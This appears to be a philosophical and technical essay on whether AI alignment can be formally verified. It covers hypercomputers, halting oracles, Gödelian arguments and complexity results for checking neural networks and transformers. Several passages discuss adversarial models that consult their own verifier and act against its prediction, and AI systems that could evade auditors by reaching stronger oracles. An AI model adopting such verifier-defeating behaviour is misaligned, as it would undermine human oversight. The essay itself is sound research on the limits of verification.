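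An endless sequence of truly random digits is almost certainly one that no Turing machine can print. Copeland and Shagrir accept that a physical source of unlimited random digits would refute the super-bold thesis, but the digits would not answer any question that someone wanted answered.

Suppose a machine that tosses fair coins could answer every halting question correctly with probability above one half. An ordinary Turing machine could then find the same answers without coins. It would go through all possible sequences of tosses, shortest first, and keep two totals, one for the probability of sequences that lead to "yes" and one for those that lead to "no". Eventually one total would pass one half, and that answer would be correct. Since no Turing machine can answer every halting question, no such coin-tossing machine can exist.

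### How to recognise a hypercomputer

In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Martin Davis imagines the unveiling of a hypercomputer. Its engineers guarantee that it will print an infinite sequence of numbers that no Turing machine can compute. However long the audience watches, it sees only finitely many numbers. Every finite list is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences, and a Turing machine with the list stored in its table could have printed the same numbers.

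A device said to solve the halting problem is a little easier to test. If it outputs that a program halts, we can run the program and wait for it to stop. If it outputs that a program never halts, running the program can refute the answer but never confirm it. Sometimes a mathematician can prove that the program runs forever, but if the proof belongs to a fixed formal system, a Turing machine could have found it too. A perfect record on the cases we can check would therefore fit a hypercomputer and an excellent theorem-proving program equally well. Unusual speed might show only that the device is a very fast ordinary computer.

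Several logicians argued about this on a mailing list in 2004. Tennant (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, suggested that if nobody can know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one. Jones (2004) replied that we could know it as well as we know the special theory of relativity, and that it is easy to see how one might refute such a claim. This is a good reply, because "All copper conducts electricity" also covers more cases than anyone will ever test, and few people conclude that there is no fact of the matter about whether it is true.

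Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worried that the argument from finite observations would also apply to ordinary computers. No finite set of tests can show that an ordinary computer really multiplies numbers, rather than doing something else with numbers too large for anyone to have tried. The philosopher Toby Ord (2004) made a similar point but thought the real difficulty with a hypercomputer is that we can't trace its steps by hand, not that we see only finitely many outputs. With an ordinary computer, we can pick any result, however surprising, and in principle work it out ourselves.

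Without this check, we would have to trust a hypercomputer mainly on the basis of a theory of how it works. Chow imagines someone asking an alleged hypercomputer whether a search for a contradiction in set theory, with a very strong extra axiom added, would ever halt. It prints "No". She might become more confident that the axioms are consistent or, if she already believed that, more confident in the physics behind the machine. Or perhaps she has learned nothing. Chow leaves open which of these is right, but it seems to depend on what she had better reason to believe beforehand. The machine's answer is some evidence that the axioms are consistent if many other experiments support the physics behind it, but very little if she has only its earlier answers to go on.

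If no signal arrives from a relativistic computer, its observer concludes that the program never halts. But no signal would arrive either if the computer burned up after a million years. She could not tell the two cases apart, so her conclusion would depend heavily on the theory behind the computer. An experiment could therefore count against the physical thesis, but mostly indirectly, by supporting a theory that implies a reliable and usable hypercomputer is possible.

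### Davis, Copeland and the burden of proof

Davis never claimed that hypercomputers are impossible. In a 1958 textbook he asked how we could ever rule out that someone might one day present us with a device, or "oracle", that computes a noncomputable function. In Davis (2004), *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, he objected that Turing's model covers any device built according to the laws of physics as we now understand them, so those who expect more bear the burden of proof. He thought it would take an "astounding" development to change this, and his example was the idea that a finite being could observe an infinite amount of time near a black hole. He also objected to Copeland's account of the history and to the slogan that the search was on for a "practicable way of implementing an oracle".

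He also objects that many proposals produce uncomputable results only because they start with uncomputable quantities. If the digits of some constant of nature encoded the answer to every halting question, a device that could read all of them would solve the halting problem. But no accepted theory allows anyone to measure a quantity to infinitely many digits. The objection doesn't apply to the relativistic computer, which starts with an ordinary program and input.

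Copeland surveyed objections to hypercomputation in 2002, and he and Shagrir later answered the argument about the burden of proof. They hold that the physical versions of the thesis are open questions, and that no one should treat them as established because of the name "Church–Turing thesis". They also think that relativistic computers come close to being physically realistic. In *Physical Computation*, they challenge Gandy's argument about discrete machines, which Davis had cited to support his own position.

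Ord agreed with Davis that discoveries in physics can shift the burden of proof, but he thought it useful to look for parts of physics that might permit hypercomputation and to ask what its impossibility would imply. Borsten and Kim have since done something like this for relativistic computers, and their results favour Davis, though not conclusively. Until someone finds a better candidate, it seems reasonable to assume that no usable device can compute more than a Turing machine can. Someone who argues that no possible verifier could fully verify AI systems can use that assumption as a premise, but the support for it has to come from physics.

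## Would a verifier beyond the Turing limit help?

Suppose that step 2 is false, and that an auditor has a device that answers questions no Turing machine can. Nobody has built such a device, and it would be hard to recognise if somebody did, but mathematicians know a good deal about what it could do. In his doctoral dissertation, Turing imagined machines that could query such a device, which he called an oracle. A halting oracle is the natural choice for an auditor. Given the text of an ordinary program and an input, it determines whether the program ever stops on that input.

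### Never opening the valve and always answering

Take a program P that controls a chemical plant. Its operators want it never to open a certain valve, whatever sensor readings it receives. They also want it to answer every reading eventually, since a controller that hangs can be dangerous too. Written out in full, the requirements are:

- **Never opens the valve:** for every input x and every number of steps t, P does not open the valve on x within t steps.
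- **Always answers:** for every input x there is a number of steps t such that P stops on x within t steps.

Anyone can check the last part of each requirement by running P on x for t steps. The difficulty comes from the infinitely many values of x and t, and "always answers" is harder because it mixes "for every" with "there is". In the 1940s Kleene and the logician Andrzej Mostowski independently used the pattern of these two phrases to sort properties into levels, now called the arithmetical hierarchy. A first-level property has only "for every" (written Π₁) or only "there is" (Σ₁) in front of a condition that a Turing machine can check. A second-level property switches once between the two, and is Π₂ if "for every" comes first and Σ₂ if "there is" comes first. "Never opens the valve" is therefore Π₁, and "always answers" is Π₂.

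A halting oracle settles the question about the valve with one query. The auditor writes a program S that goes through the inputs in the same way as the search for the forbidden string and stops if P ever opens the valve. S might run forever, so she asks the oracle whether it stops instead of running it. If S stops, some input makes P open the valve; otherwise, no input does. This works for every ordinary program, so it is full verification.

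The same trick fails for "always answers". The auditor would need a program that searches for an input on which P never stops, but no ordinary program can always recognise such an input. A search program that consulted the oracle could, but the auditor cannot ask the oracle whether that search ever succeeds, because the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs.

Using the oracle more cleverly doesn't help either. Suppose a verifier V with a halting oracle correctly decides, for every ordinary program, whether it always answers. An ordinary program can imitate V in stages. At stage s it runs V for s steps. Whenever V queries the oracle about some program, the imitation runs that program for s steps and, if it hasn't stopped by then, treats it as never stopping. If V has reached no verdict after s steps, the imitation records "always answers". The early stages may produce wrong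 verdicts, but V's real run contains only finitely many queries, so for all large enough s the imitation answers every query correctly and gives the same verdict as V.

We can now write an ordinary program D that contains this imitation and can obtain its own text. On input n, D goes through stages n + 1, n + 2 and so on, computes the verdict on itself at each stage, and stops at the first stage where the verdict is "does not always answer".

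- If V's verdict on D is "always answers", the imitation eventually settles on that verdict. For any large enough n, D then searches forever, so V is wrong.
- If V's verdict on D is "does not always answer", the imitation eventually settles on that instead. D then finds a stage with this verdict whatever n is, so it stops on every input, and V is wrong again.

Whether a halting oracle would help can depend on small differences in how alignment is defined. Melo and colleagues call a model aligned if a judge program accepts its output for every input. If a model may leave some inputs unanswered and still count as aligned, a verifier with a halting oracle can decide alignment by asking whether a search for a rejected output would ever halt. The oracle is not enough if an aligned model must answer every input.

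A stronger oracle, which decides halting for machines that have a halting oracle, could decide whether a program always answers. But it could not decide some third-level properties, such as whether the program answers all but finitely many inputs, and the hierarchy has no top level.

A device could go beyond Turing machines and still be too weak to help. Post wondered whether every such device could solve the halting problem. According to *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Infinite Parallelism?*, Friedberg and Muchnik independently showed that some could not, by constructing undecidable problems that are strictly easier than halting, although these problems seem artificial. A device that could decide "never opens the valve" for all programs could also solve the halting problem, by the same argument as for the forbidden string. A device that solved only one of the easier problems would therefore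 make step 2 false, but full verification would remain impossible.

### When the systems have the same oracle

So far the systems being verified have been ordinary programs. Let O be any oracle, however powerful, and let an O-machine be a Turing machine with one extra instruction that queries O and reads the answer. An O-machine's instruction table is still a finite text, so another O-machine can take it as input.

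**No O-machine can decide, for every O-machine and every input, whether the machine halts on that input.** The proof for ordinary Turing machines carries over. If an O-machine H could decide this, we could build an O-machine D that takes a machine's text as input and halts exactly when H outputs that the machine doesn't halt on its own text. Given its own text, D would then halt exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

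D contains H, and H uses O, so D needs O. If the systems under inspection have no access to O, D is not one of them, and the proof gives no reason to think H is wrong about any of them. A verifier beyond the Turing limit therefore defeats the impossibility argument only if the systems it checks lack the same powers.

A verifier with an oracle beyond the Turing limit would help anyone auditing AI systems that run on ordinary computers. The auditor would have to keep those systems from reaching the oracle, because a system that could query it over a network would no longer behave like an ordinary program. If such oracles became cheap, developers would probably build them into AI systems, and auditors would then need something stronger.

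Some critics have argued that the construction of D shows that hypercomputers are contradictory or arbitrary. In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu reply that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute *its own* diagonal function, the function that D computes. They point out that a Turing machine can, without contradiction, compute a function that differs from every primitive recursive one.

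Ord and Kieu list seven properties that lead to a contradiction if a type of machine has them all. Two of them are that each machine can be encoded as an input, and that machines can be combined by feeding the output of one into another. Some imaginary machines avoid the contradiction because they lack one of the seven properties, but this doesn't help an auditor much.

An accelerating machine, which completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, has a special square that it can mark once but never erase. It can mark the square if a program opens the valve, but cannot in general do so if the program never opens it, so it cannot reverse its own answers as D would have to. But an auditor would want to use the answers in further calculations. Connecting the machine to an ordinary computer that can do those calculations produces an oracle machine, and the usual limit applies again.

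Another example is a neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers of unlimited precision. Such networks could compute every function of whole numbers. They avoid the contradiction because there are more of them than there are finite texts, so no code can assign a different text to each. For the same reason, a verifier that reads finite texts could not take every such network as input.

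*Zeno machines and hypercomputation* says that solving the halting problem for a weaker class of machines is "not necessarily interesting of itself". That may be right for the theory of computation, but such a solution would matter a great deal to an auditor whose AI systems all belong to the weaker class.

### Lucas and Penrose on human insight

If human insight goes beyond what Turing machines can do, auditors may not need a device that exceeds the Turing limit. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines.

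A machine that produces statements of arithmetic has only finitely many types of operation and starting assumptions. Lucas treats these as the rules and axioms of a formal system, so the machine can produce only what the system can prove. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that includes simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. Lucas concludes that we can see G is true although the machine cannot produce it.

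Adding G to the machine's axioms creates a different machine with a new unprovable statement. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent first names a definite machine and Lucas then points to something it can't do.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises his 1994 version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. The system F′, which adds to F the statement that I am F, is also sound, so I can see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this statement, although by assumption F′ can do whatever I can. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning.

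The standard objection is that we don't know our own reasoning to be consistent, let alone sound. Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove this conditional itself. To do better than the machine, we have to know that it is consistent. If we are machines, that means knowing that we are consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

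Lucas knew of this objection, which he attributed to the logician Hartley Rogers. He answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. He also thought that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all, but we could need that assumption even if it were false. People can also take years to notice a mistake. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody refuted it until 1890. Penrose replied to such cases that only "unassailable" conclusions count, but it is hard to identify those without already knowing which conclusions will survive scrutiny.

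The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection, that a formal system matching human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Krajewski's *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?* (1988) argued that Lucas's reasoning begs the question and implies that Lucas is inconsistent. C. H. Whiteley put Lucas in the machine's position with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and other people can consistently assert it, but he can't.

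Even if Lucas were right that a human can recognise, for each machine, one true statement that the machine can't prove, an auditor would need to do much more. Verifying "never opens the valve" for all programs requires solving the halting problem. Lucas (1996), in *Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, explained that Turing's theorem suggests there is something no computer can do, but not that human minds can do it.

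### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions are absolutely unsolvable. Both could be true. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no human reasoning could ever settle it, in any formal system.

Suppose that some Turing machine can list everything people could ever prove, and that all of it is true. If people could prove, for every program that never opens the valve, that it never does, this machine would confirm every such program, which no Turing machine can do. So there would be a program that never opens the valve, although nobody could ever prove it.

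If instead no Turing machine can match human reasoning, people have some ability that Turing machines lack. They may still be unable to solve the halting problem, because Friedberg and Muchnik showed that some problems are unsolvable by Turing machines but strictly easier than the halting problem. Koellner also states the disjunction in terms of an *idealised* human mind, whereas real auditors make mistakes and run out of time.

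Gödel thought each alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, for instance, it seems it cannot be reduced to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. But Avron (2020) cites several logicians and philosophers who have strongly criticised the disjunction, and finds that no two of the formulations he collects are really equivalent. For example, the claim that the mind is more than the brain differs from the claim that no machine can simulate what the mind does in arithmetic. Only the second claim bears directly on whether a person could outperform every program at checking other programs.

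### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a more limited result that does not require people to know that they are consistent. They consider AI systems that may abstain instead of answering a question, and define three terms:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
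- A system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The paper's main theorem is that a system can have at most two of these properties. If a system is accurate and people trust it, those people can solve some problem that the system cannot.

In the simplest case, A is a deterministic system that always halts and outputs whether a given program always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, Gödel_program, that runs A on Gödel_program's own text. If A outputs "always halts", Gödel_program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts immediately.

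If A is accurate, its verdict can't be "always answers", because that verdict would make Gödel_program loop and so would be false. Gödel_program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can use this short proof to conclude that Gödel_program always answers. A can't give that verdict, and the opposite verdict would be false, so A has to abstain.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. Gödel_program now takes a program P and a trace T, a step-by-step record of A examining P. It first checks whether T is valid, which takes finitely many steps. If T is valid and ends with A approving P, Gödel_program runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0.

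If A is accurate, every program it approves always answers, so Gödel_program always answers too. Suppose A could approve Gödel_program, and let T be a record of this. Given its own text and T, Gödel_program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state in a lemma that A can never approve Gödel_program, but this is true only if A is accurate. A system that approves everything will approve Gödel_program, which then calls itself forever and produces no output, so no contradiction arises. The main theorem assumes accuracy, so it is unaffected.

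A safety version of the argument replaces "always answers" with "never enters a harmful state". The program consults A about itself, does something harmful if A classifies it as harmless, and otherwise does something harmless. The same reasoning applies as long as A always stops and never enters a harmful state itself. If A is accurate, the program is harmless, but A cannot classify it as harmless.

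Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for a decidable question, whether a program stops within T steps. Their program stops if A outputs that it won't stop within T steps, and otherwise loops forever. If A is accurate, the program doesn't stop within T steps, and a person who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. But A can't give the same answer in much less than T steps, because the program would then stop within T steps, making A wrong. The person's advantage here is saving a potentially enormous amount of work.

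### What trust adds

The person can solve these problems because she can use the premise that A is accurate, which A can't safely act on. If A concluded from this premise that Gödel_program always answers, and gave that verdict, Gödel_program would loop and the verdict would be false. She can give the same verdict without making it false, because Gödel_program consults A, not her.

She doesn't need to be human for this, since another ordinary program with "A is accurate" among its axioms could follow the same proof to the same answer. People can also end up in A's position. Suppose a program could send its question to a careful auditor, Alice, and would loop forever if she replied "always answers". If Alice is never wrong, she can't give that reply, but a colleague who trusts her can tell everyone else that the program stops. By the same standard, Alice would not be a human-level reasoner.

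The theorem is therefore not evidence that people can do what no Turing machine can, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not present it as such. They distinguish their result from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, and say they don't aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They also accept that a system that fails on their examples might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a new system to handle Gödel_program, but someone could then write a new version of the program that calls that system.

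The theorem also gives little support to human verification of AI. The person's conclusion about Gödel_program is only as reliable as her trust in A. If A wrongly approves Gödel_program, the program loops forever, and her proof has led her to a false conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to come from tests or proofs, and note that it can be mistaken.

Her premise is also much stronger than her conclusion. For A to be accurate, every program it approves must stop on every input, which is a Π₂ condition like "always answers". In the version about harmful states, no program that A classifies as harmless may ever enter a harmful state, which is a Π₁ condition like "never opens the valve". To verify one contrived program, she must assume that an AI system is right about every program it approves, and the theorem gives her no way to check that assumption.

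## Do the theorems apply to the AI systems that are built?

Step 3 of the argument is that AI systems are as varied as all programs. Rice's theorem is about programs with no limit on memory, while every computer that runs an AI system has a fixed amount. For a computer with fixed memory, even the halting problem is decidable.

### Machines with fixed memory

Melo and colleagues point out that a memory of M bits has 2ᴹ possible states. If a machine with such a memory receives no input while it runs, and each state determines the next, it must stop or begin to repeat itself within 2ᴹ steps. A checker can therefore find out whether the machine ever stops, or ever opens a valve, by simulating it for 2ᴹ steps.

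The decidability of finite-memory machines rarely helps in practice. A memory of 100 bits holds about twelve letters and has roughly 10³⁰ states. A checker that went through a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. One kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. A particular machine may allow a shortcut, but decidability doesn't guarantee one. For example, a checker can rule out that a machine will open a valve if none of the machine's instructions can do so.

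Melo and colleagues say that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a bigger one to check it, and so on. For the machine just described, though, the checker needs M bits to store the simulated state and about as many to count the steps. Its memory only has to be about twice as large, so the main obstacle is the time the check would take.

That small difference in size also blocks the adversary in the proof, a model that runs its own verifier and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, because a verifier that needs 2M bits does not fit inside a machine with M bits. But each verifier covers only machines up to a certain size, so checking a machine as large as the verifier requires a larger verifier.

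### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that are certain to halt. Many neural networks already meet this requirement. A feedforward network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each performing a fixed number of simple operations. If the input has L bits, an auditor can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output with the judge, the program that accepts or rejects outputs.

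A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading what it has written before choosing the next. It normally stops when it produces an end marker, but it may never produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. This limit does not guarantee that an agent will stop, because an agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done, and it may keep calling the model forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a step counter that covers the whole system, or a small set of final states that the system cannot leave. With about 32 final states, human specialists could examine each one carefully.

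Another proposal avoids verifying the model by filtering its outputs. A judge examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with one it is known to accept. This works for any model that halts, even one that nobody understands. But someone has to write a correct judge first, and a judge that examines one output at a time can miss harm that an agent does through a series of outputs.

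Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program N that takes a number n and does the following:

1. It runs P on x for n steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, N outputs the forbidden string. Otherwise it outputs "all clear".

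For any program P and input x, we can build a program N that halts on every input and outputs a forbidden string on some input exactly when P halts on x. A checker that could decide, for every program that always halts, whether any input leads to the forbidden string would therefore solve the halting problem. A feedforward network with fixed-length inputs avoids this problem because there are only finitely many inputs to try.

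The same problem arises in a very simple kind of language model. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers with only two attention layers, in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions. These transformers go through the text once and then accept or reject it, so they always halt.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove that transformers can test any polynomial relation between the counts of different tokens in a text. One transformer might accept a text exactly when the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's. A text with three a's and two b's would pass, since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. Such a transformer accepts at least one text exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no Turing machine can decide, for every polynomial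 equation, whether it has such a solution. It follows that no Turing machine can decide, for every two-layer transformer, whether it accepts at least one text.

If "accept" means "give a harmful answer", this is an undecidable safety question about systems that always halt. But the proof assumes no limit on the length of the text, and numbers inside the transformer that take more digits as the text gets longer.

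### Must a verifier answer for every finite structure?

Gumbau Mezquita replies that Melo and colleagues' remedy fails even for finite systems that halt. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no Turing machine can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

The proof translates the run of a machine T into a sentence. The sentence describes a finite grid with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. It requires that the first row show T's starting position, that each later row follow from the one before by T's rules, and that T halt in some row. If T halts, its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If T never halts, the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. A Turing machine that could list all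 such negations would eventually confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts, which no Turing machine can do.

Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed structure is safe, but considers this inadequate because an AI system that modifies itself could end up in a different configuration.

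Checking one machine doesn't require an answer for every finite structure. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ states whatever program it runs, and a program that rewrites itself within that memory only moves the machine from one of these states to another. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the system can acquire memory without limit, but Melo and colleagues did not have such a system in mind. Undecidability also applies only to infinite sets of questions, so the theorem does not apply to the single question of whether one fixed safety requirement holds in every finite structure.

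For a fixed environment, Gumbau Mezquita claims instead that checking safety is PSPACE-hard. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a Turing machine can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. From this hardness claim he derives a trilemma, that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once.

His conclusion is plausible, because deciding whether a program with M bits of memory ever reaches a bad state is known to be PSPACE-hard. His own argument is weaker. He assumes without proof that alignment requirements need an especially expressive logic, and he applies "PSPACE-hard" to one fixed environment, although the term describes how the work grows as the problems in a family get larger. He compares the situation to chess, but the hardness results for chess concern N × N boards of any size, and ordinary chess is a single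 finite problem that nobody has solved.

### Are language models universal?

A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A transformer that reads its input once and gives a verdict is not universal, because it always halts. With chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps and reads them back, so it can use its own text somewhat like a Turing machine's tape.

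Earlier proofs that such models are universal assumed "hard" attention, in which each position considers only the positions with the highest score. When several positions tie for the highest score, one version picks the leftmost and another averages over all of them (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). Real language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues prove universality for this kind of attention too in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025).

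A transformer with softmax attention has difficulty tracking the position of a Turing machine's head, but it can simulate a counter machine instead. A counter machine has finitely many states and a few counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can compute whatever Turing machines can. Transformers are good at counting tokens, and can use the token counts in their chain of thought to determine the counter machine's next step.

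This is enough if the input is a row of identical symbols. For arbitrary inputs the order of the symbols matters, and the basic model cannot even recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues show that it becomes fully universal when attention also depends on the distance between two tokens. They trained transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, and found that the models could handle longer inputs than they were trained on.

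In the proof, the chain of thought can grow without limit, but a deployed model has a maximum text length and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An external memory removes the first limit. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model could simulate a universal Turing machine, without any change to the model, when connected to a memory it could read and write. An agent that saves files has a similar memory. Its disk is finite, but computer scientists usually call laptops universal even though their disks are finite too.

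A universal model is one program, so its universality does not establish step 3. The variety has to come from the prompts, files and tools that people give it. Suppose we want to know whether a given agent will ever delete a certain database in response to a given prompt. The prompt could tell the agent to run an arbitrary program and delete the database if the program stops. If the agent had unlimited memory and followed such instructions reliably, no Turing machine could answer the question for every prompt. If the agent's memory is fixed, a Turing machine can, but it might take impractically long.

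### The cost of checking a neural network

In a ReLU network, a common type of feedforward network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of which units have positive sums, the output depends linearly on the input, and a standard method quickly checks whether any input that fits the pattern gives a bad output. But a network with k units can have up to 2ᵏ such patterns.

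According to *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input makes one of these networks give a bad output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is an input that produces a bad output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

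An auditor usually hopes to find that no input gives a bad output. Deciding whether this is true is co-NP-complete. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it is safe, because the proof may have to deal with an enormous number of patterns.

Transformers are about equally hard to check when text length is limited. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that checking whether a model never outputs X is co-NP-complete for transformers with two attention layers and finite arithmetic. The hard examples contain only attention and a final yes-or-no readout.

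Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove a similar result for a broader class of transformers, but show that the problem's complexity depends on how the limit on text length is written. If the limit is written as a row of strokes, with 1,000 strokes for a limit of 1,000, deciding whether some text within it gives a bad output is NP-complete. If it is written as an ordinary number, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class like NP in which the evidence can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The transformer and the texts are the same in both cases, but complexity theory measures the work against the length of the problem's description, which is much shorter when the limit is written as a number.

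Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that the question is decidable even when the text can have any length, provided the transformer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, because it can then distinguish only finitely many values. The question is NEXP-hard if the transformer can use arbitrary information about the positions of tokens.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a Turing machine can solve with an exponential amount of memory. This is because a small transformer can recognise very long counts. For example, it can accept only texts that contain the blocks 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, by comparing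 each block with the one before. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such counts in rows so that the transformer checks every step of a much larger calculation. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10.

The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether some input leads to a bad output.

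| System | Limits | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Inputs in a given range | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues |
| Transformer | Limited text length, written as a row of strokes | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Transformer with arbitrary positional information | Fixed number of bits, any text length | Decidable, but NEXP-hard | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
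| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Any text length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Two-layer softmax transformer | Unbounded precision, any text length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues, 2025 |

The difficulty of verification seems to depend at least as much on the length of the text and the precision of the numbers as on the kind of network. No deployed model reads a text of 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so the NP-complete cases are probably the closest to practice. But these are still worst-case results, as Großmann stresses, and a network that developers designed to be easy to check may not be hard to verify.

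Researchers can verify some neural networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress with feedforward networks, for which there is an annual verification competition, but say that transformers remain largely out of reach. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that exact methods can solve small cases but do not scale to softmax attention. Its method calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. The network is safe if those limits are safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive. This verifier is sound and has certified small image-recognition models with attention.

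### Agarwal's two versions

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, presents another trilemma. Her verifier should be sound, general and tractable. By "general" she means that it certifies every aligned system and covers all possible inputs, and by "tractable" that it runs in polynomial time. She argues that a verifier can have any two of these qualities but never all three, and gives three reasons:

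- Giving the right verdict over all inputs is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for universal transformers.
- If one swaps two units in a network along with their connections, its outputs stay the same but its internal workings change, and alignment may depend on those workings.
- In polynomial time a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those but differ elsewhere.

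The first reason is enough by itself if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The second reason is mistaken. Agarwal supports it with examples of systems that behave alike in training and differently afterwards, but a network with two units swapped behaves like the original on *every* input, so no new situation could reveal a difference. Her theorem also assumes both that alignment depends only on what a network computes and that it can differ between two networks that compute the same thing, which is a contradiction.

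The third reason applies to a tester who sees only outputs. A verifier can also read the network's weights or the program's text, and can sometimes use them to determine how the system behaves on infinitely many inputs at once.

In a later version of the paper, *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal avoids the conflict by making alignment depend only on inputs and outputs. She also requires completeness instead of generality, and proves two theorems. She acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, and that NP-hardness is therefore the result that matters for them. NP-hardness is a much weaker conclusion than undecidability, but it better describes the systems that companies build.

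### The extended thesis and quantum computers

If the obstacle to verification is computing time, step 2 can't rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which sets no limit on how long a calculation may take. Getting from "no ordinary computer can check this quickly" to "no verifier can check this quickly" requires the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can simulate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this thesis holds and some exotic device could check every ReLU network in polynomial time, an ordinary computer could too.

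The extended thesis is much less secure than the original. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. The best known methods for ordinary computers take longer than any polynomial as the number of digits grows. Most researchers in the field expect the extended thesis to turn out false, but Shor's algorithm does not refute it, because someone may still find a fast factoring method for ordinary computers, and engineers still have to show that large quantum computers can work reliably.

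If AI systems ran on quantum computers, some of the hardness results would be less secure than others. Undecidability would still hold, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer given enough time.

EXPSPACE-complete problems would also remain hard for quantum computers, which provably cannot solve them in polynomial time. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum calculation of polynomial length with only a polynomial amount of memory. It can work out the contributions to each result one at a time, without storing the whole list of numbers that describes the quantum state, though this may take a long time. EXPSPACE-complete problems are proven to need more than a polynomial amount of memory, so a quantum computer that solved them in polynomial time would contradict that proof.

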